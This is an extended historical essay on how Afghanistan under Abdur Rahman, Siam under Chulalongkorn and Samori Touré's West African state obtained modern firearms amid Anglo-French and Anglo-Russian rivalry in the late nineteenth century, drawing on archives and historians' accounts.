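Sir Mortimer Durand, India's foreign secretary, settled these disputes in Kabul in November 1893 with an agreement that fixed the frontier between Afghanistan and British India, now known as the Durand Line. According to Qatar Digital Library's *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads* (1933), the emir kept Asmar and gained the Birmal valley, but gave up his claim to Chagai and promised never to interfere in Swat, Bajaur or Chitral. In a separate agreement, he gave up his districts north of a stretch of the upper Oxus in exchange for land south of the river.

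In return, the Government of India raised his subsidy by six lakhs, promised him some munitions and undertook to "raise no objection" to his buying and importing more. (Wheeler puts the new subsidy at 16 lakhs, but the text of the agreement adds six to twelve, making 18.) Britain could block his arms imports because he had no route to the sea except through India, and in this clause it exchanged that power for concessions on the frontier.

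The emir still had some power. In 1892 he avoided a mission under Lord Roberts, the commander-in-chief in India, by pleading a revolt among the Hazaras, the mostly Shia people of the central highlands. He also kept Asmar, which had been one of the causes of the quarrel. He could resist because Britain had no obvious replacement for him and dreaded another Afghan war. But he lacked leverage in the strict sense because he had no other supplier.

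### The Kabul workshops

A ruler who cannot change his supplier may try to make his own arms, and Abdur Rahman had a personal interest in gunmaking. In the memoir published as *The Life of Abdur Rahman, Amir of Afghanistan* (1900), he describes learning smithing and filing as a boy in his father's workshop at Balkh, and making three double-barrelled rifles that people judged better than his teachers'.

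Sher Ali had already set up foundries and small-arms factories. Ultima Project's *British Capture of Afghan Guns During the Second Anglo-Afghan War* (2020) reports that an explosion in the powder magazine destroyed his workshops after the British took Kabul. The city could make few weapons until Abdur Rahman began building steam-powered workshops in 1887. The invasion therefore helped create the need for arms that British gifts partly met.

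The emir first hired a French electrical engineer named Jérôme, who planned an arms factory with Abdul Subhan Khan, a Kashmiri surveyor who had left British service. Jérôme insisted that the factory should employ no Englishmen, and Wheeler heard that he had stressed how useful it would be in a quarrel with Britain. The emir sent him to India to buy equipment, and he did not come back. Nobody in Kabul could operate the expensive machinery that had been ordered.

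This was the closest the emir came to using a competing supplier, and it failed partly because the equipment had to come through India. He then hired an Englishman, Thomas Salter Pyne, who first went to Kabul in 1886. *Mashin Khana*, a short history of the factory's light railway, notes that Pyne had been an overseas representative of John Fowler, the Leeds engineering firm that supplied the line. Pyne later carried messages between the emir and the British, and Britain knighted him.

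The factory's name, Mashin Khana, means "machine house". It had steam hammers, lathes and a sawmill, and its products ranged from breech-loading cannon to soap and candles. By the early 1900s it employed between four and five thousand men, and its two main machine shops held about a hundred machines. Because the country had no working supply of coal, the boilers burned wood, which was becoming scarce around Kabul.

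Wheeler puts output in 1893 at fifty muzzle- and breech-loading field guns, "a large number" of Martini-Henry rifles, and 3,000 filled cartridges a day. Over 300 working days that would be 900,000 cartridges, or about fifteen per man for an army as large as that of 1882. In 1898 British newspapers, drawing on Pyne, reported that production had risen from ten or fifteen rifles a day to twenty-five. At best these figures show what the machines could have made, and some reports were probably invented.

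Some visitors thought the rifles and guns were first-rate, while others found that workers had made parts of the mechanism badly by hand. Few workers had mastered gauges, the templates for checking a part's size, so the field guns and machine guns were unreliable.

Menelik's engineer had built a single rifle to find out whether Ethiopia could make one. The Kabul factory went much further and could replace many imported weapons, but its machines still came from abroad and Afghanistan had no steel industry. It also depended on a few foreigners. Several British workmen served under Pyne at various times, and the emir hired a geologist and a mining engineer as well, but Wheeler reported that by May 1895 Pyne was the only Englishman left in Kabul. The factory made the emir less dependent on British gifts of guns, but he still relied on the road through India.

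### Whom the emir fought

Britain paid for an army to face Russia, but the emir mostly used it against other Afghans. In April 1881 Frank Hugh O'Donnell, an Irish member of Parliament, asked whether the ammunition sent to the emir was for external defence or for repressing discontent. According to Hansard, Hartington replied that it was "quite impossible" for him to say what the emir had done with it.

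In April 1881 Britain handed Kandahar over to the emir, who had at first held back because he lacked arms, ammunition and transport, according to Qatar Digital Library's treaty collection. Ayub Khan took the city in July. Abdur Rahman marched south, defeated him on 22 September and went on to gain Herat. Money probably helped as much as rifles, because Wheeler says the emir made sure of victory by buying over part of Ayub's army. Britain had given the emir fifteen lakhs between February and June.

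The Ghilzai, a large Pashtun tribal group, rebelled in 1886. In 1888 the emir's cousin Ishak Khan, who governed the north, revolted. Badakhshan rebelled in 1889 and the Hazaras in 1891. The emir defeated them all, and Omrani (2014) writes in *The Iron Amir* that he unified the country "at a terrible cost".

No surviving list shows which British guns were used in which battles, but the subsidy was meant to pay the soldiers who fought in them. Those soldiers fought only small actions against Russia, at Panjdeh in 1885 and at Somatash in the Pamirs in 1892.

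British officials knew what the emir was doing. When the rebellion of 1888 forced Britain to cancel a mission, the British official Sir Oliver St John wrote that this was just as well, because a mission would have strengthened the emir against his own tribes and Britain owed him only its side of the bargain on foreign relations. Wheeler agreed, adding that it was not advisable for Britain to "know too much" about how the emir punished rebels. Britain's promise not to interfere in Afghan internal affairs protected the emir's independence, but it also meant that Britain did not have to answer for what he did with its money.

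British patronage thus helped Abdur Rahman build a central state, much as the rifle trade had helped Menelik in Shewa. The British guarantee probably did more than the emir's rifles to protect the frontier from Russia. The Afghans lost at Panjdeh, and Russia stopped short of Herat while Britain prepared for war and the two empires negotiated. But a stronger army made it easier for the emir to hold the country together, which Britain needed him to do to avoid occupying Afghanistan again.

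Britain also took a risk in arming Afghanistan. In 1887 the emir issued pamphlets calling Muslims to holy war against unbelievers, which by implication included the British. He never attacked India, but his grandson Amanullah did in 1919, starting a short war through which Afghanistan regained control of its foreign relations.

### Several sellers in the 1930s

Once it regained that control, an Afghan government could buy arms wherever it liked. A British file from the 1930s, now in the Qatar Digital Library, contains letters about Afghan purchases from the War Office and from British and French firms, with the Afghan legations in London and Paris taking part. A consignment of about 1931 consisted of 572 cases of fourteen magazine rifles each and 8,000 cases of a thousand cartridges each, for a total of about 8,000 rifles and eight million rounds.

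The government was also setting up a factory for nitroglycerine and cordite, a smokeless propellant, with Russian financial backing, according to another file in the Qatar Digital Library. It asked for British workers to help run the plant, while a German-Afghan trading company sought introductions to British makers of machinery. The terms of 1880 would hardly have allowed Abdur Rahman to accept Russian money for an explosives factory.

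French and German interest in the Afghan market gave the government a choice, but it is less clear that this competition led Britain to lower its price. In July 1935, according to a telegram in the Qatar Digital Library, the War Office could offer rifles from its large stocks of unused 1914-pattern weapons at £3 each, including bayonet and delivery to Karachi. In August 1936, according to another telegram there, the Afghan prime minister accepted British terms for 25,000 rifles at £3 6s 6d each, or about £83,000 in all. The price had risen by about a tenth, although the buyer was now to pay by instalments, which may account for the difference.

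Patronage had not ended completely, either. Correspondence in the Qatar Digital Library shows that in 1934 the Government of India was still giving financial help for Afghan arms purchases, including 200 small-calibre rifles. The 25,000 rifles of 1936 were to land at Karachi, where the emir's Hotchkiss guns had stopped more than forty years before.

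## Protection by rivalry without military parity: Siam

Rivalry between two strong powers can help a weaker state get arms, when one power or its merchants will sell what the other withholds. It can also protect the state, however badly it fights, by giving each power a reason to keep the other out. Afghanistan, the other buffer state, had both kinds of help, because Britain armed the emir and promised him help against Russia. Siam relied mainly on the second. King Chulalongkorn bought modern weapons, but in July 1893 two French warships fought their way past his new forts in about half an hour. Siam lost a great deal of land that year and more later, but it remained independent.

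### Guns, ships and Danish officers

Unlike Menelik and Abdur Rahman, Chulalongkorn had his own seaport, so he could order from European factories without asking a neighbour for transit. To guard the Chao Phraya, the river to Bangkok (Europeans called it the Menam), he bought ten 6-inch breech-loading guns from the British firm Armstrong. According to siamrat.blog's *The Crouching Tiger Guns of Paknam*, each weighed five tons and stood on a "disappearing" carriage, which lifted the gun over the fort wall to fire. The recoil pushed it back down so the crew could reload under cover. Seven guns stood in a fort at the river mouth and three in an island fort at Paknam, about seven kilometres upstream. The Siamese first test-fired the guns at the river mouth on 28 May 1893.

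The navy was weaker. Until the 1880s, two court factions controlled most of Siam's steamships and used them largely for display and diplomacy, according to *The Procurement of Warships and Naval Armaments by the Royal Thai Navy* (Moonsuwan, 2025). The king did not unite them in one naval department until 1887. In 1890 he bought the *Makut Rajakumar*, which was still his only iron warship in 1893. The four vessels that fought beside it that year were wooden government ships, and many of the guns on board were obsolete or in poor repair.

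Danish officers commanded much of this force. Denmark had no colonies in the region and no claim on Siamese land, so hiring Danes carried little political risk. But many of the Danish officers could not speak to their men.

None of these purchases needed a quarrel between Britain and France. Armstrong sold to governments that could pay, and Siam could pay.

### The crisis of 1893

France wanted the land east of the Mekong, where Siam ruled the Lao principalities rather loosely, and claimed it in the name of Annam, its protectorate in Vietnam. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) traces the British response through official archives and private papers. In November 1892 the Siamese legation in London asked for a modified form of British protectorate. In December it offered a treaty in which Siam would cede no land without British approval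 and Britain would protect Siam from annexation. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, refused both proposals because he feared the French reaction, and he told France that he would not interfere in its settlement with Siam.

On 12 March 1893 Auguste Pavie, the French minister in Bangkok, formally demanded the east bank of the Mekong. The king refused. In April the British Foreign Office advised Siam to give up part of the east bank "and save the rest". Between late March and May, three French officials set out for the Siamese posts there, each with about a hundred soldiers or militiamen. According to *The French Army and Siam, 1893–1914* (Sablon du Corail, 2011), they held nearly 650 kilometres of the bank by the end of May, with hardly any fighting.

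Siam did try to retake the posts. In May its troops captured a French captain on the river and surrounded the French post on Khone island. The Siamese had artillery and Austrian Mannlicher repeaters, which outranged the single-shot Gras rifles of the Vietnamese troops fighting for France. Only one platoon of French marines carried the newer Lebel. Yet between 14 and 20 July about 400 French and Vietnamese soldiers took a chain of river forts from 1,500 to 2,000 defenders. The attackers' commander lost one man and estimated that his force had killed 300 defenders.

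Sablon du Corail blames the defeat on poor training. Siam had no standing army, so officials had raised the men in haste and by force. Most were Lao, with little reason to die for the king of Siam, and they fired too quickly, from too far away and too high. A French observer in Bangkok wrote in June that the authorities put these men in uniform and thought this made them soldiers.

The better-known battle took place at the mouth of the Chao Phraya on the evening of 13 July (Jeshurun and Sablon du Corail give the 14th). France had sent the gunboat *Comète* and the sloop *Inconstant* towards Bangkok. The French government then agreed with the Siamese minister in Paris that the ships should wait outside the river, but the telegram arrived too late. The Siamese had blocked all but a narrow passage of the channel with sunken hulks and mines. When the ships followed a small mail steamer in, the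 outer fort fired warning shots, then fired on them. The steamer ran aground, but the two warships broke through, passed the island fort in the dark and anchored off the French legation by ten o'clock. Fifteen Siamese and two French sailors died.

The fort guns hit the *Inconstant* at least twice, but their crews barely knew how to use them. siamrat.blog quotes Herbert Warington Smyth, a British official in Siamese service, who heard that the fort's commander had three other officers, only one of whom spoke Siamese. They ran from gun to gun, giving orders the gunners could not understand. A few hours before the battle, the Danish commander of the island fort had told Smyth that his men "had never fired a shot of the big guns". On one Siamese ship, the main gun broke through the deck after its second shot.

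Moonsuwan puts more weight on equipment and planning. The French ships had wooden hulls too, but they were faster and carried quick-firing guns, while Siam relied too heavily on its forts and had laid only sixteen mines. Both accounts can be right, since the Armstrong guns had been in working order for less than seven weeks.

On 20 July France gave Siam 24 hours to recognise the French claim to the east bank of the Mekong and a month to withdraw its troops, and threatened a blockade. Chulalongkorn accepted on the 29th. France then occupied the port of Chanthaburi, on the coast south-east of Bangkok, as security and kept a garrison there until January 1905. Siam also paid three million francs, about seven per cent of a year's state budget. *On His Majesty's Foreign Service* (Jintrawet, 2021) converts this to about 1.76 million baht. A treaty of 3 October confirmed the cession of what became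 Laos. Its fourth article (*Treaty Between France and Siam*) allowed Siam police but no armed force in a strip 25 kilometres wide along the west bank of the Mekong and in the provinces of Battambang and Siem Reap, in what is now Cambodia.

### What Britain would fight for

Britain did nothing to defend the forts or the east bank. On 15 July the Siamese minister in London asked for naval help, and Rosebery told his envoy in Bangkok to make clear that none was coming. Rosebery had sent a couple of warships to Siamese waters, partly to show the British public that he was not idle.

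On 25 July the French chargé d'affaires in London suggested that France might give up its claims on the upper Mekong if Britain let it annex Battambang and Siem Reap. Rosebery thought the provinces were so close to Bangkok that losing them would put Siam's independence at risk. When France announced its blockade on 30 July, he took it as a cover for seizing them. He and Lord Dufferin, the ambassador in Paris, threatened war, and France left the provinces to Siam. Jeshurun argues convincingly from the two men's private letters that the provinces caused the war scare, though diplomatic histories have often blamed the blockade itself.

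Rosebery explained his reasons to the prime minister, Gladstone, in August. If France took Siam, it would place a great military power on India's eastern frontier. Britain also had almost all of Siam's foreign trade and expected France to shut it out with tariffs. Neither reason depended on how well the Siamese had fought or applied to the Lao lands across the Mekong. According to siamrat.blog, annexation was also less likely because the French parliament was about to rise for the summer.

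This protection was narrower than what Siam had asked for in 1892. Siam could not choose which land the protection covered, and it learned the limits only as France reached them.

### The declaration of 1896

Rosebery then tried to turn his threat into an agreement, proposing a joint guarantee of Siam with France and China and a neutral strip between the British and French possessions on the upper Mekong. Neither plan succeeded. Instead, his successor Lord Salisbury and the French ambassador in London signed a declaration on Siam on 15 January 1896. The American ambassador in Paris sent Washington the official text, printed as Eustis, *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*.

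Each power promised not to send troops into the basins of the Menam and three smaller rivers, or onto the neighbouring coast, without the other's consent. Neither would seek any privilege there that was not equally open to the other, or make a separate agreement letting a third power do what it had itself renounced. They could, however, act together to uphold Siam's independence. Siam was not a party and had no means of enforcing these promises.

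Bangkok and the rice plain around it lay inside this area. The Lao plateau to the north-east, Battambang, Siem Reap and nearly all of Siam's Malay territory lay outside. In his covering despatch, which The London Gazette published on 21 January, Salisbury denied that leaving them out cast doubt on the king's title to them. He had chosen the Menam valley because it was "the area which affects our interests as a commercial nation". To get the agreement he conceded Mong Hsing, a small district on the upper Mekong that both powers claimed.

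Others viewed the 1896 agreement less favourably. A cable from London in the New Zealand Herald's *The Mekong Dispute* reported that Siam kept the Menam valley and that France and Britain divided the rest, with Britain gaining the right to expand in Malaya. In April 1904 the two governments moved much closer to such a division. FCDO's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam, Madagascar* (1905) confirms the promises of 1896 and recognises British influence west of the Menam basin and French influence to the east.

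| Territory | Inside the area of 1896? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Menam valley, with Bangkok | Yes | Remained Siamese |
| Land west of the Mekong, opposite Luang Prabang and around Champassak | No | Ceded to France, 1904 |
| Battambang and Siem Reap | No | Ceded to France, 1907 |
| Kedah, Perlis, Kelantan and Terengganu | No | Ceded to Britain, 1909 |
| The rest of the north-eastern plateau, with Khorat | No | Remained Siamese |

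In 1907 Siam lost to France the two provinces over which Britain had threatened war in 1893. By then French control of Battambang no longer posed the same danger to Bangkok, because France had promised not to advance further.

Jeshurun argues that the 1896 declaration, not the 1904 Entente, secured Siam's independence, and that the later cessions followed from it. The table mostly supports this. But the north-eastern plateau also had no guarantee, yet Siam kept it. Something else must have helped there, whether Siamese diplomacy, French caution or the cost of governing a large, poor region. Jeshurun worked from British and French records, and he concedes that the Bangkok archives might show more of what Siamese diplomats achieved.

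The declaration was a supplier agreement in the wider sense, a bargain between powers with claims on the same territory. Siam could no longer offer either power an exclusive concession in the Menam valley to win its help against the other. In 1890 Britain had settled another rivalry with France by recognising a French protectorate over Madagascar. In Siam, by contrast, each power cared too much about the centre to let the other have it, so they agreed to leave it alone.

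### Rearming with Japanese help

The declaration did not restrict arms sales, and Siam went on buying, slowly at first. In 1899, by Sablon du Corail's figures, it allotted little more than a million baht to defence, less than the indemnity of 1893. French Indochina's military budget was about twenty times as large. From 1898 the navy fitted quick-firing guns from Armstrong and Hotchkiss, and by 1903 it had three more warships to support the *Makut Rajakumar*, though all three were slower.

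Siam's leaders concluded from the events of 1893 that no European power would rescue them. Russia, whose friendship they had cultivated, had advised them to accept the French terms. In *The Role of Japan in the Establishment of the Siamese Modern Armed Forces*, Boontanondha (2024) uses Thai archives to show how they turned to Japan. In 1895 the Japanese minister in Berlin told Siam's consul there that only a thorough reform of the army would let Siam hold out against France, and offered military training. Japan wanted a market and influence in the region, and it did not want France to take Siam.

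In 1902 Siam ordered 21,125 rifles and 20 million cartridges through the trading house Mitsui. Siam wanted an 8-millimetre bore, larger than that of Japan's own service rifle, and the Japanese agreed to make it. When two Siamese officers went to inspect the order in 1903, the Japanese showed them secret arms factories. In 1906 Japan gave Siam machine guns and sent an officer to teach their use. Siam also bought torpedo boats from the Kawasaki yard. It invited bids from several countries for a cartridge factory and took Japan's, the cheapest, but bought the generating plant from the United States to avoid depending too much on Japan.

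Siam did benefit from supplier rivalry here, and Japan met some of its terms. Siam had less leverage over training. The Japanese envoy promised that Siamese cadets could join Japan's naval academy alongside Japanese students if Siam ordered ships and guns from Japan and hired Japanese staff. Siam sent ten cadets in 1906, but the Japanese navy refused to admit them because it would have had to admit the Chinese as well. The cadets studied engineering at Kawasaki's shipyard instead. European academies had at least let Siamese students into most classes.

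Buying from Japan also put Siam's other protection at risk. The army took delivery of the machine guns as quietly as it could. In 1907 rumours of an order for four torpedo boats alarmed the French, and the British minister in Bangkok raised the matter with the king's American adviser. A year earlier another adviser, Edward Strobel, had reported that the foreign affairs committee of the French Chamber wanted talks with Britain about disarming Siam in exchange for neutralising the Menam valley. The two powers had already agreed to leave Siam's centre alone, and they might also have agreed to disarm it. But the committee's recommendation was not yet French policy, and Siam kept its army.

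### What the new army was for

Siam introduced conscription in 1905, along with a much larger budget. Historians disagree about whom the army was meant to fight. Boontanondha (2025), in *Rethinking National Defence During the Reign of King Chulalongkorn*, takes up the view that the king chiefly wanted more control over his own country. Paul Chambers, in *Knights of the Realm*, holds that Siam built its modern forces to put down internal rivals, not to fight foreign wars. Noel Battye's 1974 thesis, the most influential work on the subject, links army reform to the centralisation of power. Chulalongkorn wanted to get rid of the armed followings that princes and nobles kept.

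The king's appointments support this reading. Chaophraya Surawongwatsak had studied artillery in Britain and was among the best-trained officers in the country, but he never commanded a regiment or a division. The king distrusted sons of the great noble families and gave the important posts to princes, including his younger brothers.

Boontanondha's work on Japan supplies much of the evidence that Siam bought arms for external defence. Siam stationed Japanese officers at Chanthaburi, close to French Indochina, after the French had left. Its leaders thought they might one day have to fight a European power, and wanted a cartridge factory so that they could keep fighting if imports stopped. The naval purchases are harder still to explain by internal politics, because mines and torpedo boats are of little use against disobedient nobles. In 1905 Prince Abhakara, a naval officer, drew up a plan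 to stop an enemy fleet in the Gulf of Siam, with a main base on the island of Si Chang. Moonsuwan reports that the plan would have cost 160 million baht over sixteen years, when the navy had three million a year. The prince accepted that the enemy would reach Bangkok if Si Chang fell, and that his plan would only delay an attack on the city.

The two purposes overlapped on the frontier. France had taken the Lao lands partly by arguing that Siam did not properly govern them, so a king who tightened his hold on a distant province also weakened the next French claim to it. Battye's evidence about appointments shows whom the king trusted to command, but it is weaker evidence of which enemy he had in mind, since a ruler who feared both France and his nobles would also have chosen his brothers.

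In 1905 the French general commanding in Indochina reported that Siam's troops were no threat, in numbers or in quality. The next year, Siamese manoeuvres near Khorat with 9,000 men ended after a fortnight because the medical services could not cope. By 1910 a French captain, Billotte, thought that Siam could field 25,000 men within two or three years, besides an elite gendarmerie of 8,000 that Danish officers had trained. He put military spending at 37 per cent of the Siamese budget, though another estimate for these years is 23 per cent. But the French parliament had cut the garrison of Indochina from 47 battalions in 1905 to 23 in 1909, and Billotte worried most about China's army.

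## Buying through merchants across a colonial border: Samori Touré

Unlike Chulalongkorn, who could order guns from Armstrong and have them shipped to Bangkok, Samori Touré had no port, no patron and no legation in Europe. While France was trying to conquer his state, he bought modern rifles from merchants in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, a colony of France's rival Britain. This was private supply, in which merchants in a rival's colony sell arms to a ruler, whether or not the colony's government wants them to.

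Private sales alone do not show that Samori got his rifles because Britain and France were rivals. British officials may have let the rifles through to hinder France, but traders may also have sold them for profit while officials ignored the trade or failed to stop it. In that case Samori mainly needed a port outside French control, whatever the port's government thought of France.

### Between the Niger and Freetown

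French columns advanced south-east from posts on the Senegal river to the upper Niger, where they occupied Bamako in February 1883. By then Samori ruled from the north of present-day Sierra Leone to the Sassandra river in Ivory Coast, according to Gueye and Boahen (2021) in *Initiatives et résistances africaines en Afrique occidentale de 1880 à 1914*, a chapter of UNESCO's history of Africa. Freetown lay on the coast, beyond his south-western border. To stop caravans between Freetown and his territory, the French needed either British help or control of the land along the route.

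Fighting between Samori and the French began in 1882. In 1885 the French occupied Buré, a goldfield that paid for many of his purchases, and three of his armies forced them out by threatening to surround them. A treaty of March 1886 let him keep his rights there. Harvey (2020) reports in *Technological Resistance* that during the negotiations France wanted him to buy firearms only from its trading posts in Senegal, which would have made his enemy his only supplier.

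Legassick (1966), in *Firearms, Horses and Samorian army Organization 1870–1898*, says Samori expected the treaty to bring him modern weapons from France. France had no intention of sending them, and began giving repeating rifles to his enemy Tiéba, who ruled Sikasso to the north-east. In March 1887 Samori signed another treaty, giving up the left bank of the Niger, including Buré, and accepting a French protectorate. He may have thought France would now help him against Tiéba.

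The next month Samori besieged Sikasso with 12,000 men. The French encouraged revolts in his newly conquered lands and tried to cut off his supplies from Sierra Leone. He gave up the siege in August 1888. Like Italy in Ethiopia, France could use gifts of arms to strengthen one African ruler against another.

### From muskets to repeaters

Legassick divides Samori's supply into three stages. At first his men carried muskets from the coast, mostly from Freetown. Between mid-1891 and mid-1892 he replaced the muskets with breechloaders and repeaters, which he obtained by negotiating directly with Freetown traders. The French advance then cut him off from Freetown, at least partly, and from 1893 to 1898 he looked for new sources through the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast (now Ghana).

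Gueye and Boahen, who rely on the French historian Yves Person's work on Samori, date the change much earlier. In their account he began buying modern rifles through Sierra Leone in 1876 and studied them to find the models that suited him best. From 1885 he replaced his Chassepots, whose bulky cartridges spoiled in the damp climate, with two other French weapons, the single-shot Gras and the Kropatschek, a Gras with a tube of cartridges under the barrel.

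Both accounts can be right if the early purchases were small. Binger, a French officer who visited Samori's camp at Sikasso in 1887, described eighteen men whom Samori called his *tirailleurs*, or riflemen. Only eight of them had a Gras or Chassepot rifle, and Samori's infantry then numbered at least 30,000.

Another French officer, Péroz, who had visited Samori in the 1880s, wrote that Samori's soldiers had guns that could not hit anything beyond thirty paces. In the campaign of 1891–92, Péroz came under accurate fire from 700 yards. Legassick warns that Person found both officers unreliable, and Péroz the worse of the two. But in 1892 the French seized repeaters on their way from Freetown to Samori, which supports the later date for large deliveries.

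Samori's men had French Chassepots and Gras rifles, as well as American Winchesters and German Mausers, some of them altered to fire the Gras cartridge. A French history of Guinea names one of his suppliers as the Maison Bolling. Most of his ammunition came from Spandau, the Prussian arsenal, and each box apparently contained a small bottle of perfume for one of his wives.

### Gold, ivory and captives

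Samori bought his rifles mainly with gold and ivory. He also traded captives and horses in the Sahel, the dry country to the north, and in the Mossi states to the north-east. Harvey writes that Samori obtained some of the gold and ivory in exchange for slaves, so captives helped pay for rifles even when the Freetown merchants bought no slaves.

Legassick roughly estimates that a musket cost between 12,000 and 25,000 cowries, the shells used as money, that a horse cost about sixteen times as much, and that a repeating rifle cost perhaps two to four captives.

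The loss of Buré made payment harder. Bertho and Rodet's *Essai d'histoire locale by Djiguiba Camara* presents a history that Camara, a Guinean who worked for the colonial administration, completed in 1955. His family had served in Samori's armies. In Camara's account, Samori paid for weapons in about 1891 partly by collecting jewellery from all the women in the country. His general Bilali, stationed near the Sierra Leone border, traded tusks, gold, cattle and rubber for arms. An army of hunters killed elephants for the ivory.

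Samori, like Menelik, used conquest to pay for rifles. But Menelik's territory was growing while he bought them, whereas Samori had to buy most of his rifles after losing his best source of gold.

### The gunsmiths

Samori's blacksmiths could already repair muskets. Camara attributes the first copies of modern rifles to a jeweller named Siaki Caba, who went to Saint-Louis, the French capital in Senegal, with Samori's son Karamoko and studied European weapons. Karamoko continued to France, where the French deliberately showed him their military strength. He came home in 1887 urging a softer policy towards them. According to Camara, he also brought back Gras rifles, so the French may have supplied some of the rifles used as models.

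After his defeat at Sikasso, Samori expanded rifle-making at Téré, a village in the Kankan district, and divided the work among teams. Smiths extracted iron from the nearby mountains and tried to remove its impurities. Other workers made the parts, Siaki Caba and his assistants corrected mistakes, and a final team assembled the rifles.

Camara says that Samori's workshops made five new guns a week, or about 260 a year. At that rate, 6,000 rifles would have taken 23 years. Oswald (2022), in *Africa During the Scramble*, says about twelve a week but gives no source. Harvey reports that Samori employed more than 400 smiths, but much of their work was repair, or making one good gun out of several broken ones. The emir of Afghanistan's factory reportedly made about as many guns in a day as Samori's workshops made in a week.

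Accounts of the copies' quality also differ. Gueye and Boahen say that the smiths could reproduce the Gras and the Kropatschek in every detail. Camara, who admired the smiths, admits that the grooves in the barrels and the iron had defects, which would have made the rifles less accurate and weaker. Witnesses disagree about whether the smiths copied the Gras or the Kropatschek, whose magazine would have made it harder to copy by hand.

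Person used Camara's history as a source, so their accounts of the workshops are not independent. But French officers also reported the copies, so there is little doubt that Samori's smiths made working rifles.

The smiths in these workshops first reused cartridge cases that French soldiers had left on the battlefield, and later imported copper from Sierra Leone and Liberia to make their own. They could keep Samori's rifles working and replace some losses, but they could not have rearmed his troops in a year, as the Freetown traders did. Camara's view that the workshops ended much of the army's dependence on the outside world therefore seems too generous.

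### How many modern rifles?

Gueye and Boahen estimate that Samori had about 6,000 rifles in 1893 and used them until his defeat in 1898. Some may have been single-shot, since French writers often counted *fusils à tir rapide* (rapid-firing rifles), a term historians have used broadly. Echenberg's *Late nineteenth-century military technology in Upper Volta* (1971) applies "rapid-firing arm" to every breechloader, including those without a magazine. Legassick found that French sources gave different figures for the repeaters alone. Oswald says that Samori never had more than 5,000, without citing a source.

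Samori's six thousand breechloaders were far fewer than the tens of thousands Menelik had at Adwa, but many for the region. According to Echenberg, most firearms in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), to the north-east, were muzzle-loaders.

Ammunition was probably scarcer than rifles. At a powder store at Tukoro, the French captured 70,000 cartridges, fewer than twelve for each of 6,000 rifles, and 80,000 cartridge cases. Samori no doubt kept ammunition elsewhere, but the cases show how much his army depended on refilling them.

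The new weapons changed how Samori fought. In 1887 he relied on a large army that could besiege a town. By the early 1890s he preferred smaller, mobile forces that surprised the French and withdrew, because French artillery could destroy any walls he defended. He recruited deserters from the French colonial army, who helped train his men. In September 1891 he defeated the French at Dabadugu.

In January 1892 Colonel Humbert invaded the centre of Samori's state with 1,300 handpicked riflemen. Samori met him with 2,500 of his best soldiers, who fought hard for every position but lost about a thousand men, while the French lost about a hundred. Samori's men now had many modern rifles, but they had no artillery, and some of the French troops carried the new Lebel repeater. Samori decided not to fight another such campaign and to move his state eastwards, out of French reach.

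### What the British allowed

Sierra Leone's government sought trade with Samori before he asked for British protection. In 1879 the governor, Sir Samuel Rowe, wrote to chiefs in the interior to encourage commerce, and Samori sent messengers to Freetown the following year. According to Hansard, another messenger told a British officer, Major Festing, on 25 August 1885 that Samori wanted the Queen to take all his territories under her protection.

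Rowe did not report this to London until June 1886, and he dismissed it as "a mere expression of politeness". By then Samori had signed his first treaty with France. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in April 1892 that Samori had since repudiated his French treaties and asked for British protection again. The government had refused because of his earlier commitments to France.

Gueye and Boahen think Samori's original offer was a manoeuvre to gain a strong ally that would make France respect his independence, and that he did not want a new ruler. Britain had less reason to accept the offer than it later had to defend part of Siam, because it had no comparable interest on the upper Niger.

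British policy on arms is less clear. Gueye and Boahen say that in May 1890 Samori signed a treaty with the British in Sierra Leone that let him buy growing quantities of modern weapons for the next three years. If so, Britain knowingly helped to arm him. Legassick does mention a British mission to Samori that year, led by a man named Garrett, and Samori's large purchases of 1891–92 fall within the three years. But the minister who described Britain's dealings with Samori in 1892 mentioned no such agreement, though he had been asked about protection, not arms. Two months after the supposed treaty, Britain signed the Brussels Act, which banned the sale of modern rifles to Africans across much of the continent.

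The timing of the purchases also fits commercial motives better than a British plan to obstruct France. Freetown's merchants began selling Samori modern rifles in larger numbers than before at about the time Britain settled part of its quarrel with France, his enemy. On 26 June 1891, the two governments agreed on part of the boundary between Sierra Leone and the French protectorate. The newspaper *Le Figaro* reported that Britain had thereby recognised French possession of the sources of the Niger.

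By the end of 1893 British policy had turned against Samori. That December Sir Edward Grey, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that Africans could legally buy only unrifled flintlocks and ordinary trade powder, according to Hansard. The same month British troops attacked Samori's soldiers in the Konno district of Sierra Leone's hinterland. Harvey notes that some European traders ignored the ban. But they could no longer supply Samori easily, since the French now held much of the country between him and Freetown.

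Britain and France remained rivals. According to Hansard, the colonial secretary, Lord Ripon, said in February 1894 that their forces appeared to have clashed in Sierra Leone, where the boundary was still "very uncertain". But by then both powers were fighting Samori, so he could no longer use their rivalry to buy arms.

### New routes, 1893–98

Samori moved east, emptying villages and destroying food supplies so that the French could not live off the land. For a time he could still buy arms through Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, an independent republic. In 1894 a French officer was killed when he surprised a convoy carrying arms from there, and Samori lost the route that year. The Monrovia trade is good evidence that private suppliers could use an open port in an independent state and did not need a rival colonial power.

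Samori's new state lay in the north of the Ivory Coast, centred on Dabakala. Blacksmiths from Bonduku, a trading town to the east, moved there to work for him. Legassick traces the new arms supply along old trade routes from the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast, some of which passed through the town of Kong. There is little evidence of how many arms came this way. Binger and a British traveller, Freeman, both described Bonduku, but neither seems to have seen guns on sale there.

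Anglo-French rivalry may have made this refuge less safe. In 1893 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand, marching inland from the Ivory Coast, urged Paris to occupy Kong before either Samori or the British could. France then sent an expedition under Colonel Monteil, partly to keep Britain out. It met strong resistance from the Baule people, and Samori's army drove it back early in 1895.

Samori then occupied Gyaman and western Gonja, on the edge of the Gold Coast. He hoped for an alliance with the Asante kingdom, but Britain occupied its capital in 1896. In March 1897 his son Sarankenyi Mori defeated a British column near Wa. Samori now had British forces to the south and east and French forces to the north and west.

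Samori tried once more to set France and Britain against each other. Both wanted the town of Bouna, so he ceded it to France. Gueye and Boahen say the plan failed. In June 1898 the two governments signed a convention that settled their boundaries in the region, including the frontier between the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast.

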